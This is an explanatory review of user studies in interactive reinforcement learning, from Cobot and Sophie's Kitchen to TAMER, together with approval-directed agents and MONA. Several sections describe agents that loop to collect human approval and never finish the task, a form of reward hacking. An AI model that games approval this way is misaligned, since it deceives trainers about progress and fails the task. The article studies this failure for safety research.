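# Agents that maximize human approval: what user studies in interactive reinforcement learning found

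## Agents that choose what a person is predicted to approve

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person trains a software agent or a robot without writing code. The person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, and a learning program uses those signals to adjust the agent's behaviour. Researchers have used the method to train agents that play Tetris or cook in simulation, characters in text-based online worlds, and physical robots.

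*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a typical session. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, trained a simulated robot named Kermitbot to find water in a small maze. Each worker first learned the task by steering the robot to the water three times with the arrow keys. The arrow keys were then disabled, and the worker could only give reward with the slash key, which flashed the screen blue, or punishment with "z", which flashed it red. Several quick presses sent a stronger signal than one. The robot moved about once every 800 milliseconds. After a practice round, the real session ran until the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps, which took about four minutes. Trainers whose robots finished in the better half earned 25% more.

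The program counted each press of the slash key as +1 and each press of "z" as −1, though nobody told the trainers this. Because people react late, it credited each press to whatever the robot had been doing 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. It then used these presses to fit the approval model, which predicts how much reward the trainer would give for any move in any part of the maze. Knox and Stone write this model as R̂_H. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) uses the more common notation, Ĥ(s,a).

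### The vocabulary, with the robot

In Ĥ(s,a), *s* is a state, meaning the situation the agent is in, and *a* is an action. Kermitbot's state is the cell it occupies in a 30-cell maze. Its actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policies in this maze take the robot from the start to the water in 19 moves.

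Reward is the number an agent receives after an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the rule that produces it, such as 0 for reaching the water and −1 for every other move. Here the trainer produces the number by pressing keys, and it is called human reward. Human reward can be positive or negative, and pressing "z" gives a negative reward.

Most reinforcement learning programs look further than one reward. They try to make the return as large as possible, and the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk:

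return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The designer picks the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the trainer will give +1 for the nineteenth move, which lands the robot on the water. At the start, that reward is worth 0.83 to the robot if γ is 0.99, 0.15 if γ is 0.9, and nothing if γ is 0. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning it counts only the reward for its present action.

Tasks can also be episodic or continuing. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give trips through a maze as an example of an episodic task, one that breaks naturally into separate attempts. In both versions of Kermitbot's maze, the trainer sees the robot reach the water and reappear at the start. In the episodic version, reaching the water ends the attempt, so reward earned after the restart doesn't count towards the moves before it. In the continuing version, that reward still counts, discounted,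 towards the earlier moves.

### Two ways to score the same robot

The learning objective is what the designer builds the agent to maximize, such as predicted human reward with γ = 0.99. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, which here is to reach the water quickly. The agent has access to the task objective only through the trainer's key presses, so a high score on the learning objective does not guarantee a high score on the task objective.

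Suppose that a trainer's key presses have produced a model that predicts +1 for every step towards the water and −0.5 for every step back, and that the robot is one cell short of the water in the episodic version. Stepping in earns +1 and ends the attempt. Stepping back and then forward again earns a net 0.5, and the robot can keep adding to its total by repeating the pair for as long as the attempt lasts.

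With γ = 0, the program compares +1 with −0.5, and the robot steps into the water. With γ = 0.99, shuttling forever is worth (−0.5 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²), or about 24.6, while finishing is worth 1, so the robot never finishes. This behaviour scores very well on the robot's learning objective but is useless to the trainer.

The result depends on details that a trainer would hardly notice. Shuttling would not be worthwhile if stepping back carried a penalty of −1. It would also not be worthwhile in the continuing version of the task, where stepping into the water starts another lap of 19 rewarded moves and endless laps are worth 100.

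Knox and Stone found the same split with models of real people's approval. They used mountain car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already trained agents on this task. Knox and Stone froze the approval model from each person's session and had a new agent practise against it for 4,000 attempts. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score by the end of practice, because the car reached the 400-step limit without getting to the top. Yet with every model, the car collected more predicted approval per attempt than it did with γ = 0. The researchers watched the cars from five of the models, and all five were repeating the same movements in a loop.

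Knox and Stone point out that the original 19 people were training a myopic agent and never saw a car circle, so they had no chance to punish it. The experiment shows that the two objectives can lead to different behavior when the approval is recorded. Finding out whether a person giving live feedback would tolerate the circling would take a different experiment.

### What an agent can do with approval

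The simplest option is to maximize the predicted approval of the next action. The program looks up Ĥ(s,a) for each of the four moves and takes the one with the highest value. TAMER, an algorithm that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, uses this rule and supplies the approval model in the Kermitbot experiments. Setting γ = 0 simplifies the program, which only has to predict approval and can skip the hard problem of planning. But the trainer has to micromanage, because a myopic robot rewarded only for reaching the water learns almost nothing about what to do twelve cells away.

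An agent can instead maximize the sum of future approval. In principle, the trainer then only needs to reward the robot for reaching the water, since it can work out which moves lead there. If the usual corridor is blocked, the robot can look for another way round, because its model still includes the reward at the end. It might even find a better route than any the trainer knew. But it will also find any loop that keeps earning approval, as the shuttling robot did.

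The third option is to treat approval as a message about what the trainer wants. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, explain the difference with a two-year-old who gets candy for using the toilet. The child might conclude that the toilet is a good source of candy, or might infer from the parents' reaction that using the toilet is the right thing to do, as the parents hope.

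Their formal version of that second learner keeps a list of policies that the teacher might have in mind, and uses Bayes' rule to update how likely each one is:

P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π\*)

Here π\* is a candidate for the teacher's intended policy, and fᵢ is the feedback that followed action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The learner then takes the action most likely to be correct. If Kermitbot worked this way, a blue flash after a right turn would raise the probability of every policy that turns right at that spot. Ten more flashes for the same turn would only raise that probability further. Approval is not added up, so the program would gain nothing by moving back and forth to collect more of it.

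These options overlap more than their descriptions suggest, and papers classify TAMER differently. The 2019 survey and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) group it with methods that read feedback as reward. The 2026 paper describes TAMER as replacing the task's reward with predicted human reward. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) groups it with methods that read feedback as a comment on behaviour, roughly "that was good" or "that was bad".

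*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared a learner that maximizes reward with one that treats feedback as a judgment of each action. It showed that the two can choose different actions only if the reward maximizer counts future feedback. A myopic agent (γ = 0) can therefore be correctly classified as either, and its success can't show which reading of approval is correct. Testing that requires an agent that plans ahead.

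### The link to AI safety

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent in 2014, in a text that Arbital hosts as *Approval directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano offers this as an alternative to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

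Christiano's proposal and TAMER use nearly the same rule to choose actions, but they differ in the kind of approval they predict. Christiano means the judgement an overseer would reach after, say, a few hours of thought, whereas Kermitbot's trainers had well under a second. User studies can therefore test what happens when an agent learns approval from real people and acts on its predictions, but none of their trainers judged nearly as carefully as the overseer Christiano proposes.

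*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training methods for future AI systems, cites both Christiano's proposal and earlier work by Knox and Stone on myopic learning from human feedback. Its method trains an agent to choose each step only for that step's immediate reward, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. The agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a trick that would raise its reward several steps later. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and meant it for much more capable ones.

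### Which studies count as evidence

A study can show what an approval-maximizing agent does with a person only if a live human gives the feedback and that feedback changes what the agent does next. In one of Knox and Stone's Kermitbot experiments, a trainer whose robot used γ = 0.9 reported that the reward key got little response and only the punishment key worked. Trainers who notice such things change how they train, which recorded feedback can't capture.

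By this standard, several well-known experiments serve only for comparison. In 2015, Ho and colleagues asked 76 people, across two experiments, to reward and punish virtual dogs whose movements were fixed in advance. Participants in the second experiment still rated the dog's responsiveness at 3.45 out of 5 on average, and none chose the lowest rating, "not responsive at all". Such experiments can show how people give approval, but not what a learning agent would have done with it.

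Some papers provide direct evidence in only some of their experiments. The 2019 paper by Ho and colleagues used a preprogrammed dog in its second set of experiments and real learning algorithms in its third, so the third set counts as direct evidence. MacGlashan and colleagues used a preprogrammed dog to study feedback, then trained a physical robot with their own algorithm. The frozen mountain car models are harder to classify because the approval came from live trainers, but the agents that went in circles had no contact with those trainers.

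Simulated approval is an even weaker stand-in for people's approval. In the 2025 experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, language models and formulas supplied the approval. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) shows one way that simulated raters can differ from people. Eight people rated recorded clips of agents at work and, unlike the simulated raters, often gave different ratings to clips that the task's own reward scored about the same.

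Few studies use live people, and those that do tend to be small. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened 199 records on robots published from 2020 to 2025. Twenty publications met their criteria, which included real participants and measurements of both the robot and the person. Ten of those were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones did not recruit the kinds of people who would eventually work with the robots. Kermitbot also had few trainers. The first experiment to vary γ had 7 to 10 usable sessions for each value, too few to detect much besides a large effect.

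## The first studies of people rewarding software agents, 2001 to 2008

One of the earliest studies, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), had far more trainers than Kermitbot did. Between May and October 2000, 254 users of the online community LambdaMOO rewarded or punished Cobot, a software agent that operated there. They could train it whenever they liked or ignore it.

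### Cobot's actions and its feedback

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world laid out as a mansion, where people type both speech and actions, such as hugging or comforting someone. Cobot, a software agent, had been in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people, since September 1999. It kept statistics on who interacted with whom. It also answered questions about those statistics and made basic conversation, but only when someone addressed it first. The researchers wanted Cobot to act without being prompted, and they let users' approval shape which actions it took.

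Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users it had never seen interact. Four other actions raised sports or politics, either by proposing the topic or by quoting a sentence from that section of the *Boston Globe*. The last two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces, for example, that they are tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who agrees joins in.

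Users trained Cobot by typing "reward" or "punish". Hugs also counted as rewards and spanks as punishments, but with less weight. The program credited all feedback to the last action that Cobot had started by itself, then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. A hug that came two minutes after a roll call was therefore credited to the roll call, even if the user was thanking Cobot for answering a question. The researchers treated such mistakes as noise.

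Some of these errors may not have been random. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes users competing to move up Cobot's list of "playmates", which ranked people by how much they interacted with it. Hugs counted as reward, so anyone who hugged Cobot to climb the list was also training it.

### Combining many people's approval

Cobot learned a separate policy for each user. The features it used to describe a situation included how active that user was, how many of the user's friends were present, which room Cobot was in, and whether there had just been a roll call. For each feature, Cobot stored one number per action, which was positive if the feature's presence made the action more likely and negative if it made the action less likely. One feature was always on, so its numbers reflected what the user liked regardless of circumstances.

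When several users were in the room, Cobot drew its action from a mixture of their policies. This stopped a few keen trainers from controlling its behaviour for everyone. It also kept each learning problem small, which mattered because Cobot received fewer than 700 training examples a month.

For the details of the mixture, the Cobot papers refer to Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Shelton starts from the problem that one person's reward of 2 is not comparable with another person's reward of 1. If the program simply added them up, people could gain control by exaggerating. Shelton instead gives everyone present the same total voting power:

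π(x,a) = Σₛ αₛ(x) vₛ(x,a) / Σₛ αₛ(x)

Here π(x,a) is the probability of taking action *a* in situation *x*, and vₛ(x,a) is the share of person *s*'s vote that goes to that action. The weight αₛ(x) is the share of their voting power that the person uses in that situation. Each person's weights add up to 1 across all situations, so using more in one leaves less for the others. The program uses past rewards to estimate what each person wants, then votes on their behalf. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody could get more reward by changing only their own. Shelton argues that this removes any advantage from "lying" about one's rewards.

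A simulation in the same paper shows another problem with adding rewards. An agent moves around a map with two loops, and two sources each reward it for following a different loop. An agent that maximizes the total can circle one loop forever, because switching to the other would not increase the total. With voting, the agent picks a loop at random each time it reaches the junction.

In the Cobot logs, a trainer whom the researchers call User S gave about 1.5 points of reward or punishment each time they responded to an action, while User M gave about 1.0, which is the kind of difference that worried Shelton.

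### Whose preferences Cobot learned

Cobot started 63,123 actions on its own in five months. Users rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of the 254 users, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 responded to 50 or more, including User M, who responded to 594.

For most users, the policy Cobot learned stayed close to random choice. However, User M's policy chose roll calls with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for random choice, and User S's chose comments on the mood of the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11. When either user was in the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences, and it became more even again when they left.

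A few users had preferences that depended on the situation. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its own room to train it, and seemed to want different things from it in private.

For User M, the actions that earned the most reward, the actions the policy favoured and the actions Cobot took matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that a live person's approval can steer an agent in a messy public setting, but it comes from very few people. The researchers called the results "preliminary but compelling" and considered the experiment virtually impossible to replicate because it depended on one particular community.

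### Approval that faded

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which in most reinforcement learning experiments would mean the agent had failed to learn. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. One is that tastes change. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so a feature they liked at first could annoy them a few months later. The other is that satisfied people stop giving feedback. Users M and S both gave less of it over time, although Cobot had learned what they liked.

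The researchers consider the record of Users M and S strong evidence that people go quiet when they are satisfied. But the two users may instead have been losing interest in training a chat program. The logs do not show which explanation is right, because bored users go quiet too.

Whatever the cause, fading feedback violates a basic assumption of ordinary reinforcement learning: that an action keeps earning the same average reward in the same situation. Suppose an agent estimates how much approval an action gets, and moves that estimate 30% of the way towards each new reward. After ten rewards of 1, the estimate is 0.97. If the user then stops responding because they are satisfied, and the agent counts each silence as 0, five more repetitions lower the estimate to 0.16. The agent will soon prefer something else, even though the user still wants the original action. This did not happen to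 Cobot's policy for User M, but it could happen to any agent that treats silence as zero approval.

Cobot also had no goal apart from pleasing people, so nobody could check whether pursuing approval had led it away from some other goal.

### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) gave people a simulated robot in a computer game, Sophie, that had to learn to bake a cake. The task was to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. One successful sequence takes 28 actions, and the kitchen has roughly 10,000 possible states. Sophie received a reward of −0.04 for every step before the goal. A disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave a reward of −1 and restarted the attempt.

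The 18 trainers gave Sophie feedback by dragging the mouse up to send a green, positive message or down to send a red, negative one. The length of the drag set a value between −1 and 1. Trainers could not tell Sophie what to do, but they could click on an object to show that a message was about that object. The learning program did not use this information; the researchers had added the option only to see how people would use it. Trainers stopped when they felt ready and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone.

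Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a value Q(s,a) for each action in each state. The value estimates the reward that will follow, including discounted later rewards. After every action, the program makes this update:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The reward is *r*, the next state is s′, and the maximum is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate is 0.3 and the discount factor γ is 0.75. Ignoring the per-step penalty, a first reward of +1 raises an action's value from 0 to 0.3. The next time Sophie takes the action that leads to that state, the value of this earlier action rises by about 0.07 without any feedback of its own. Approval spreads back to earlier actions in this way, but discounting shrinks a reward of 1 for the last of 28 actions to about 0.0004 at the start, so praise for the finished cake alone would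 hardly have influenced Sophie's first moves.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that all but one of the trainers taught Sophie the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

### Rewards for the next action

The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. The clearest sign was that 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf at the start of the game. Leaving it there is no part of baking a cake, so the reward makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. For eight of the trainers, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object that Sophie had last used.

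Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that a reward is for something the agent has already done. Q-learning therefore credits an anticipatory reward, which the trainer means for the next action, to the previous one. If Sophie has just put the empty bowl back on the shelf and the trainer rewards the bowl to mean "pick it up", Sophie learns that putting it back was good. If the trainer then praises Sophie for picking it up, Sophie has learned to value both actions, even though together they achieve nothing.

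### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a trainer's messages were positive. Most trainers already leaned positive in the first quarter of their sessions, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that Sophie was earning more praise by improving.

The researchers suggest that people treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several trainers said they expected it to learn better from praise. People may also have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent shows the effect of a punishment only when it next faces the same choice, so it can appear to ignore its trainer. The study's results cannot show how much each explanation contributed.

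A more recent experiment supports the idea that social feeling affects the feedback people give. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), people critiqued a robot's movements as it worked, and the balance of positive and negative feedback varied with how cute they found the robot.

If trainers were generous enough, Sophie could have the same incentive not to finish as the shuttling robot. Sophie's trainers sent an average of 0.77 messages per action. If every message had full strength and came regardless of what Sophie did, the net reward would be about 0.30 per action. The penalty of 0.04 per step would reduce that only slightly. With a discount factor of γ = 0.75, continuing forever would be worth about 1.06, slightly more than a single full-strength reward for finishing the cake.

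Real trainers give praise more selectively, which helps explain why Sophie usually learned to bake. Knox and Stone later studied how positive the rewards from 46 trainers were, and linked positive rewards to agents that loop without finishing the task.

The Sophie and Cobot studies cannot show what happens when an agent always takes the action with the highest predicted approval, because neither agent had a model of approval. Sophie chose at random among the actions with the highest or nearly highest Q-values, which combined people's approval with the game's penalties and expected later rewards. Cobot drew its actions at random from several people's policies, so it was never certain to take even a strongly preferred action.

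### Trainers who learned about their learner

The number of feedback messages per action rose over the first three quarters of a session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to fall, as it had for Cobot. In interviews, trainers said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping. The conditions may also explain the difference. Sophie's trainers had one session and a payment that depended on the result, while Cobot's users on LambdaMOO had five months and nothing at stake.

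Many trainers at first sent messages by clicking on particular objects, then stopped and told the researchers that these messages "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the program treated these messages like any other.

If a learner takes feedback at face value, a trainer who becomes more generous misleads it as much as one who stops giving feedback. Actions Sophie discovers late in the session earn more reward than equally useful ones it discovered early, only because the trainer has become more involved. Q-learning also benefits most from rewards early in training, when these trainers gave the fewest.

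### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving trainers a separate way to send hints. In the redesigned game, trainers could right-click an object to mark it with a yellow square. Sophie paused briefly before each action and, if an object was marked, chose at random among the actions involving it. Left-button messages still worked as rewards and updated the Q-values. A trainer could now steer Sophie toward picking up the bowl without also rewarding its previous action.

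The researchers also made Sophie look for one second at the objects involved in each action it was considering. A long series of glances showed the trainer that Sophie was uncertain and left time for a hint. This was an early attempt to influence a trainer's input through behaviour built into the agent. The researchers also planned to have Sophie undo its last action after a punishment, where possible, so that trainers could see that the punishment had registered.

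*Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, reports that an agent designed around these habits learned more quickly and effectively. The guidance channel improved learning by narrowing the actions that Sophie tried, but it did not solve the problem of interpreting approval. The researchers later added a separate button for encouragement, which addressed that problem more directly. Trainers who had the button put less encouragement into the reward channel, so their rewards came closer to being judgements of single actions, as the learning program assumed.

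## TAMER: taking the action with the highest predicted approval, 2008 to 2013

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It learns a model of the trainer's approval and takes whichever action the model rates highest, unlike the programs behind Cobot and Sophie. It ignores any reward that a programmer has written for the task. Knox and Stone described the algorithm in *TAMER* (2008) and tried it on the computer game Tetris. They extended it to faster tasks in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

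### How the program learns from a key press

In the Tetris version, an action is the final resting place of a falling piece. The program describes each possible placement by how it would change 22 features of the board. They include the heights of the ten columns, the height of the tallest one, the nine differences between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes, meaning empty squares with a block somewhere above them. The approval model is a weighted sum of those changes:

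Ĥ(s,a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₂f₂₂

Here fᵢ is the change in one feature and wᵢ is the weight the program has learned for it. When the trainer gives feedback *h*, the program corrects every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × (h − Ĥ(s,a)) × fᵢ

The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the feedback and the prediction. The step size α sets how far one piece of feedback moves the weights. This is supervised learning, in which a program fits its predictions to labelled examples. Here the examples are placements, labelled by the trainer's key presses.

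Suppose the program used only two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column, with a step size of 0.1. Both weights start at 0, so the program predicts 0 for every placement and picks one at random. The piece makes two holes and raises the tallest column by one row. The trainer presses the punishment key once, so *h* is −1 and the error is −1 − 0 = −1. The weight for holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2, and the weight for height becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1.

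The program compares two placements for the next piece. Standing the piece upright would raise the tallest column by two rows and make no holes, for a prediction of 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2. Laying it flat would raise the column by one row and make one hole, for a prediction of −0.3. The program stands the piece upright because −0.2 is the higher prediction.

If the trainer now gives a reward of +1, the error is 1.2 and the weight for height rises from −0.1 to 0.14. The weight for holes stays the same because the number of holes did not change. The program now predicts approval for building higher, although the trainer meant to praise the absence of holes. Undoing that will take a few punishments for tall stacks. With smaller steps, a single reward distorts the weights less. Knox and Stone (2009) suggest a step size of 0.01 or less in their online instructions for building a TAMER agent.

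The same instructions explain how to convert Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, into TAMER. The main changes are to set γ to 0, replace the coded reward with the trainer's feedback, always take the highest-rated action, and skip the update when the trainer has pressed nothing. The last change keeps TAMER from unlearning what its trainer liked when feedback fades, as it did for Cobot.

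A TAMER agent never tries actions just to learn about them. Knox and Stone found that it did not need to, because repeated punishment lowers an action's predicted approval until another action's is higher. This relies on the trainer recognizing that the current action is poor. If there is a better action that the trainer has never thought of, the agent may never try it.

### Feedback that arrives late

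Tetris pieces land less often than once a second, so the program can credit any feedback to the previous placement. The car in mountain car acts about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a person has seen an action and pressed a key, the car has taken several more.

TAMER therefore divides each press among recent actions according to how likely each one was to have prompted it, based on how long people take to react. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) based their proposed curve of reaction times on a 1984 experiment that timed people as they searched a display and pressed a button. For mountain car, Knox and Stone used a simpler rule that treats every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

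For example, if a press comes just as the car finishes its fourth action in 0.6 seconds, the latest action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier, too recently for anyone to have reacted to it. The action before it overlaps the 0.4-second window for 0.1 seconds and gets 0.25. The two oldest overlap it for 0.15 seconds each and get 0.375 apiece. The program multiplies each action's features by its credit, adds the results, and updates the weights as though the trainer had judged that mixture. Some credit will nearly always go to actions the trainer did not mean, and the program relies on further feedback to correct the resulting errors.

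### The case for looking no further than the next action

Knox, Fasel and Stone use checkers to defend TAMER's short horizon. A coded reward for checkers is typically 0 until the game ends, so a program has to work out which of its moves won or lost the game. A human trainer can punish a bad move immediately, even if it loses no pieces, because they can see it will lead to trouble. On this view, the feedback already reflects the action's long-term effects.

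Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, compare human reward to a noisy sample of the return the trainer expects from an action. If that is right, the action with the highest predicted approval is also the best in the long run, as far as the trainer can tell. Adding up future approval would then be a mistake, because the agent would count the same eventual success again at every step towards it.

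The argument depends on a claim about how people give feedback, which Knox, Fasel and Stone present as an untested conjecture. They also conjecture that trainers raise their standards over time, which fits the first claim poorly. A dog trainer, for example, might at first praise a dog for approaching a wall and later only for touching a circle painted on it. The same action then earns less praise later on, although its long-term value is the same. TAMER can follow such changes because its constant step size gives recent feedback more influence than old feedback, but its predictions then depend on the trainer's current standard as well as the action's value.

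In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone later gave a separate reason for myopia: farsighted agents can fall into the approval-collecting loops described earlier.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) note that myopic agents are harder on the trainer, who has to foresee where each action leads and judge it within moments. Trainers in the mountain car study first drove the car themselves until they knew roughly what the fastest route looked like. They were then instructed to respond consistently and very soon after each action, not to settle for a car that merely reached the goal, and never to react to something they only expected to happen. That last rule excludes the anticipatory rewards that most of Sophie's trainers gave. The results below therefore come from people who had learned how to teach this program, and may be better than trainers without this preparation would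 achieve.

### Tetris: fast learning and a low ceiling

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had no background in computer science. Each had two practice runs and then trained a new agent, which took about 15 minutes. The best trainer won a choice of Russian vodka or a dinner.

By their third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own score:

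| Method | Lines in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The comparison leaves out the games trainers watched while practising, but TAMER learned far faster even with those included. Its advantage disappears if the other programs have thousands of games to learn from.

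Feedback dropped sharply after the third game. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth, saying they did not think they could make the agent any better. The agents kept playing and retained what they had learned, and one cleared 809 lines in its ninth game. Since the agents' policies were no longer changing, Knox and Stone attributed the variation in later scores to the random order of the pieces.

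The low ceiling was due at least partly to the software, rather than to a limit on what people can teach through approval. Knox and Stone suspected that small, constant-sized updates suited Tetris badly, or that a weighted sum of 22 features could describe a good policy but not a trainer's approval. A later experiment supports them. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues gave the agent 46 features and let volunteers recruited online train it as much as they liked for a week. The 16 who used the ordinary interface produced agents that averaged 926.5 lines, about 14 times the earlier score. The study changed both the features and the training time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

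Averages also hide many failures. In one experiment by Knox, Glass and colleagues, 79 people trained Tetris agents. After 720 placements, 23 of the agents cleared at most one line per game, 47 cleared more than 100, and very few fell in between. Tetris magnifies differences in skill because every cleared line lowers the stack and leaves room to clear more.

The agents' design contributed to some of these failures. The designers had built 60 of the 79 agents to sometimes take lower-rated actions, to study how trainers would respond, and those agents learned less well on average. Of the 19 that always took the top-rated action, 16 passed the researchers' bar of more than 10 lines per game and three failed. The overall failure rate of 23 in 79 therefore overstates how often the standard version failed.

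### Mountain car: the trainer makes the difference

Mountain car allows a closer comparison because Knox and Stone ran both kinds of learner themselves. Nineteen people each trained three cars, the first for practice, with 20 attempts per car. These sessions also produced the approval models that Knox and Stone later reused with other discount factors. They compared the human-trained cars with Sarsa, which received a coded reward of −1 for every step before the goal. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well over the first 3 attempts and another to do well over 20.

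On average, TAMER did better than the 3-attempt version of Sarsa throughout. It beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts and performed about as well after that. Its total time over all 20 attempts was lower than that of either Sarsa version. The comparison favored Sarsa because it left out the tuning, which took at least fifty rounds of trial and error.

Results again varied widely between trainers. Cars taught by the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. All the human-trained cars used the same learning program, so apart from luck, the difference must come from the trainers. Technical training does not seem to explain it, since the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

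### A robot that learned five behaviours

Tetris and mountain car have official scores, but *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, used TAMER for behaviour that only a person could define. Their wheeled robot, Nexi, could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still. It chose an action based on the distance and direction of an object the trainer carried around the room. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for reward and one for punishment.

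Knox taught Nexi five behaviours this way. The learning algorithm stayed the same, and only his feedback and his handling of the object differed.

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Minutes of active training |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach it and stop close by | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until facing the opposite direction | 5.9 |
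| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object is close in front | 4.7 |
| Magnetic control | Move as though the object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 |

Unlike the Tetris program, Nexi's program predicted approval for an action by averaging the feedback from the most similar situations in which Nexi had taken that action. It also pulled predictions towards zero, more strongly when the remembered situations were less similar. Without this, one or two early punishments might have stopped Nexi from ever trying the action again.

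Several sessions failed before these successes, nearly always because Knox and the robot had different information about what was happening. The most common cause was the motion-capture system that tracked the object. When Knox carried the object out of the cameras' range, the program kept using its last known position, and Knox often didn't notice.

Suppose Knox was teaching Nexi to go to the object and had carried the object out of range behind the robot. The program would still place the object in front, so Nexi would keep driving forward. Knox would correctly see that the robot was heading the wrong way and punish it. But the program would record a punishment for driving forward with the object in front, so Nexi would learn not to do what Knox wanted.

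The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. Knox then taught the four remaining behaviours in four consecutive sessions. The alarm probably helped a great deal, but by then he also had a better training strategy and half a day more practice.

Timing caused the other main confusion. Nexi took a moment to start moving after the program chose a new action, so the program could credit the new action with feedback Knox meant for the old one. The researchers made each action last long enough for him to see it, 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the rest.

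Knox, Stone and Breazeal cite an experiment in which people steered a robot using either full video or a display limited to what the robot could sense. People with the limited display did worse at the task, but the robot learned more from their demonstrations.

The Nexi study shows that TAMER can learn quite different behaviours from approval alone. Its only trainer had also helped to design the system, so the study can't show how often an ordinary user would succeed.

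### What happens to a trainer's mistakes

A TAMER agent has no standard apart from its trainer's. In the 2008 paper, Knox and Stone write, "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct." That suits a toy tantrum, which nobody would want to write a reward function for. In Tetris, the agent's score depends on whether the trainer judges moves correctly.

A trainer's occasional slips do little harm. If a trainer punishes a bad move nine times out of ten and accidentally rewards it once, the average feedback is −0.8, and the agent will still avoid the move. But a trainer who wrongly believes the move is good will reward it every time, so the predicted feedback rises towards +1 and the agent makes the move whenever it can. More feedback from the same person only teaches the agent to predict that mistaken approval more accurately. Low standards have a similar effect, because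 once a trainer is satisfied and stops giving feedback, the agent keeps repeating the same passable play.

The user studies fit this account, though none traced a particular misjudgement by a trainer to the agent's behaviour. The clearest sign of it is the gap between good and bad mountain car trainers. In Nexi's failed sessions, by contrast, the feedback was sound but the program attached it to the wrong situation.

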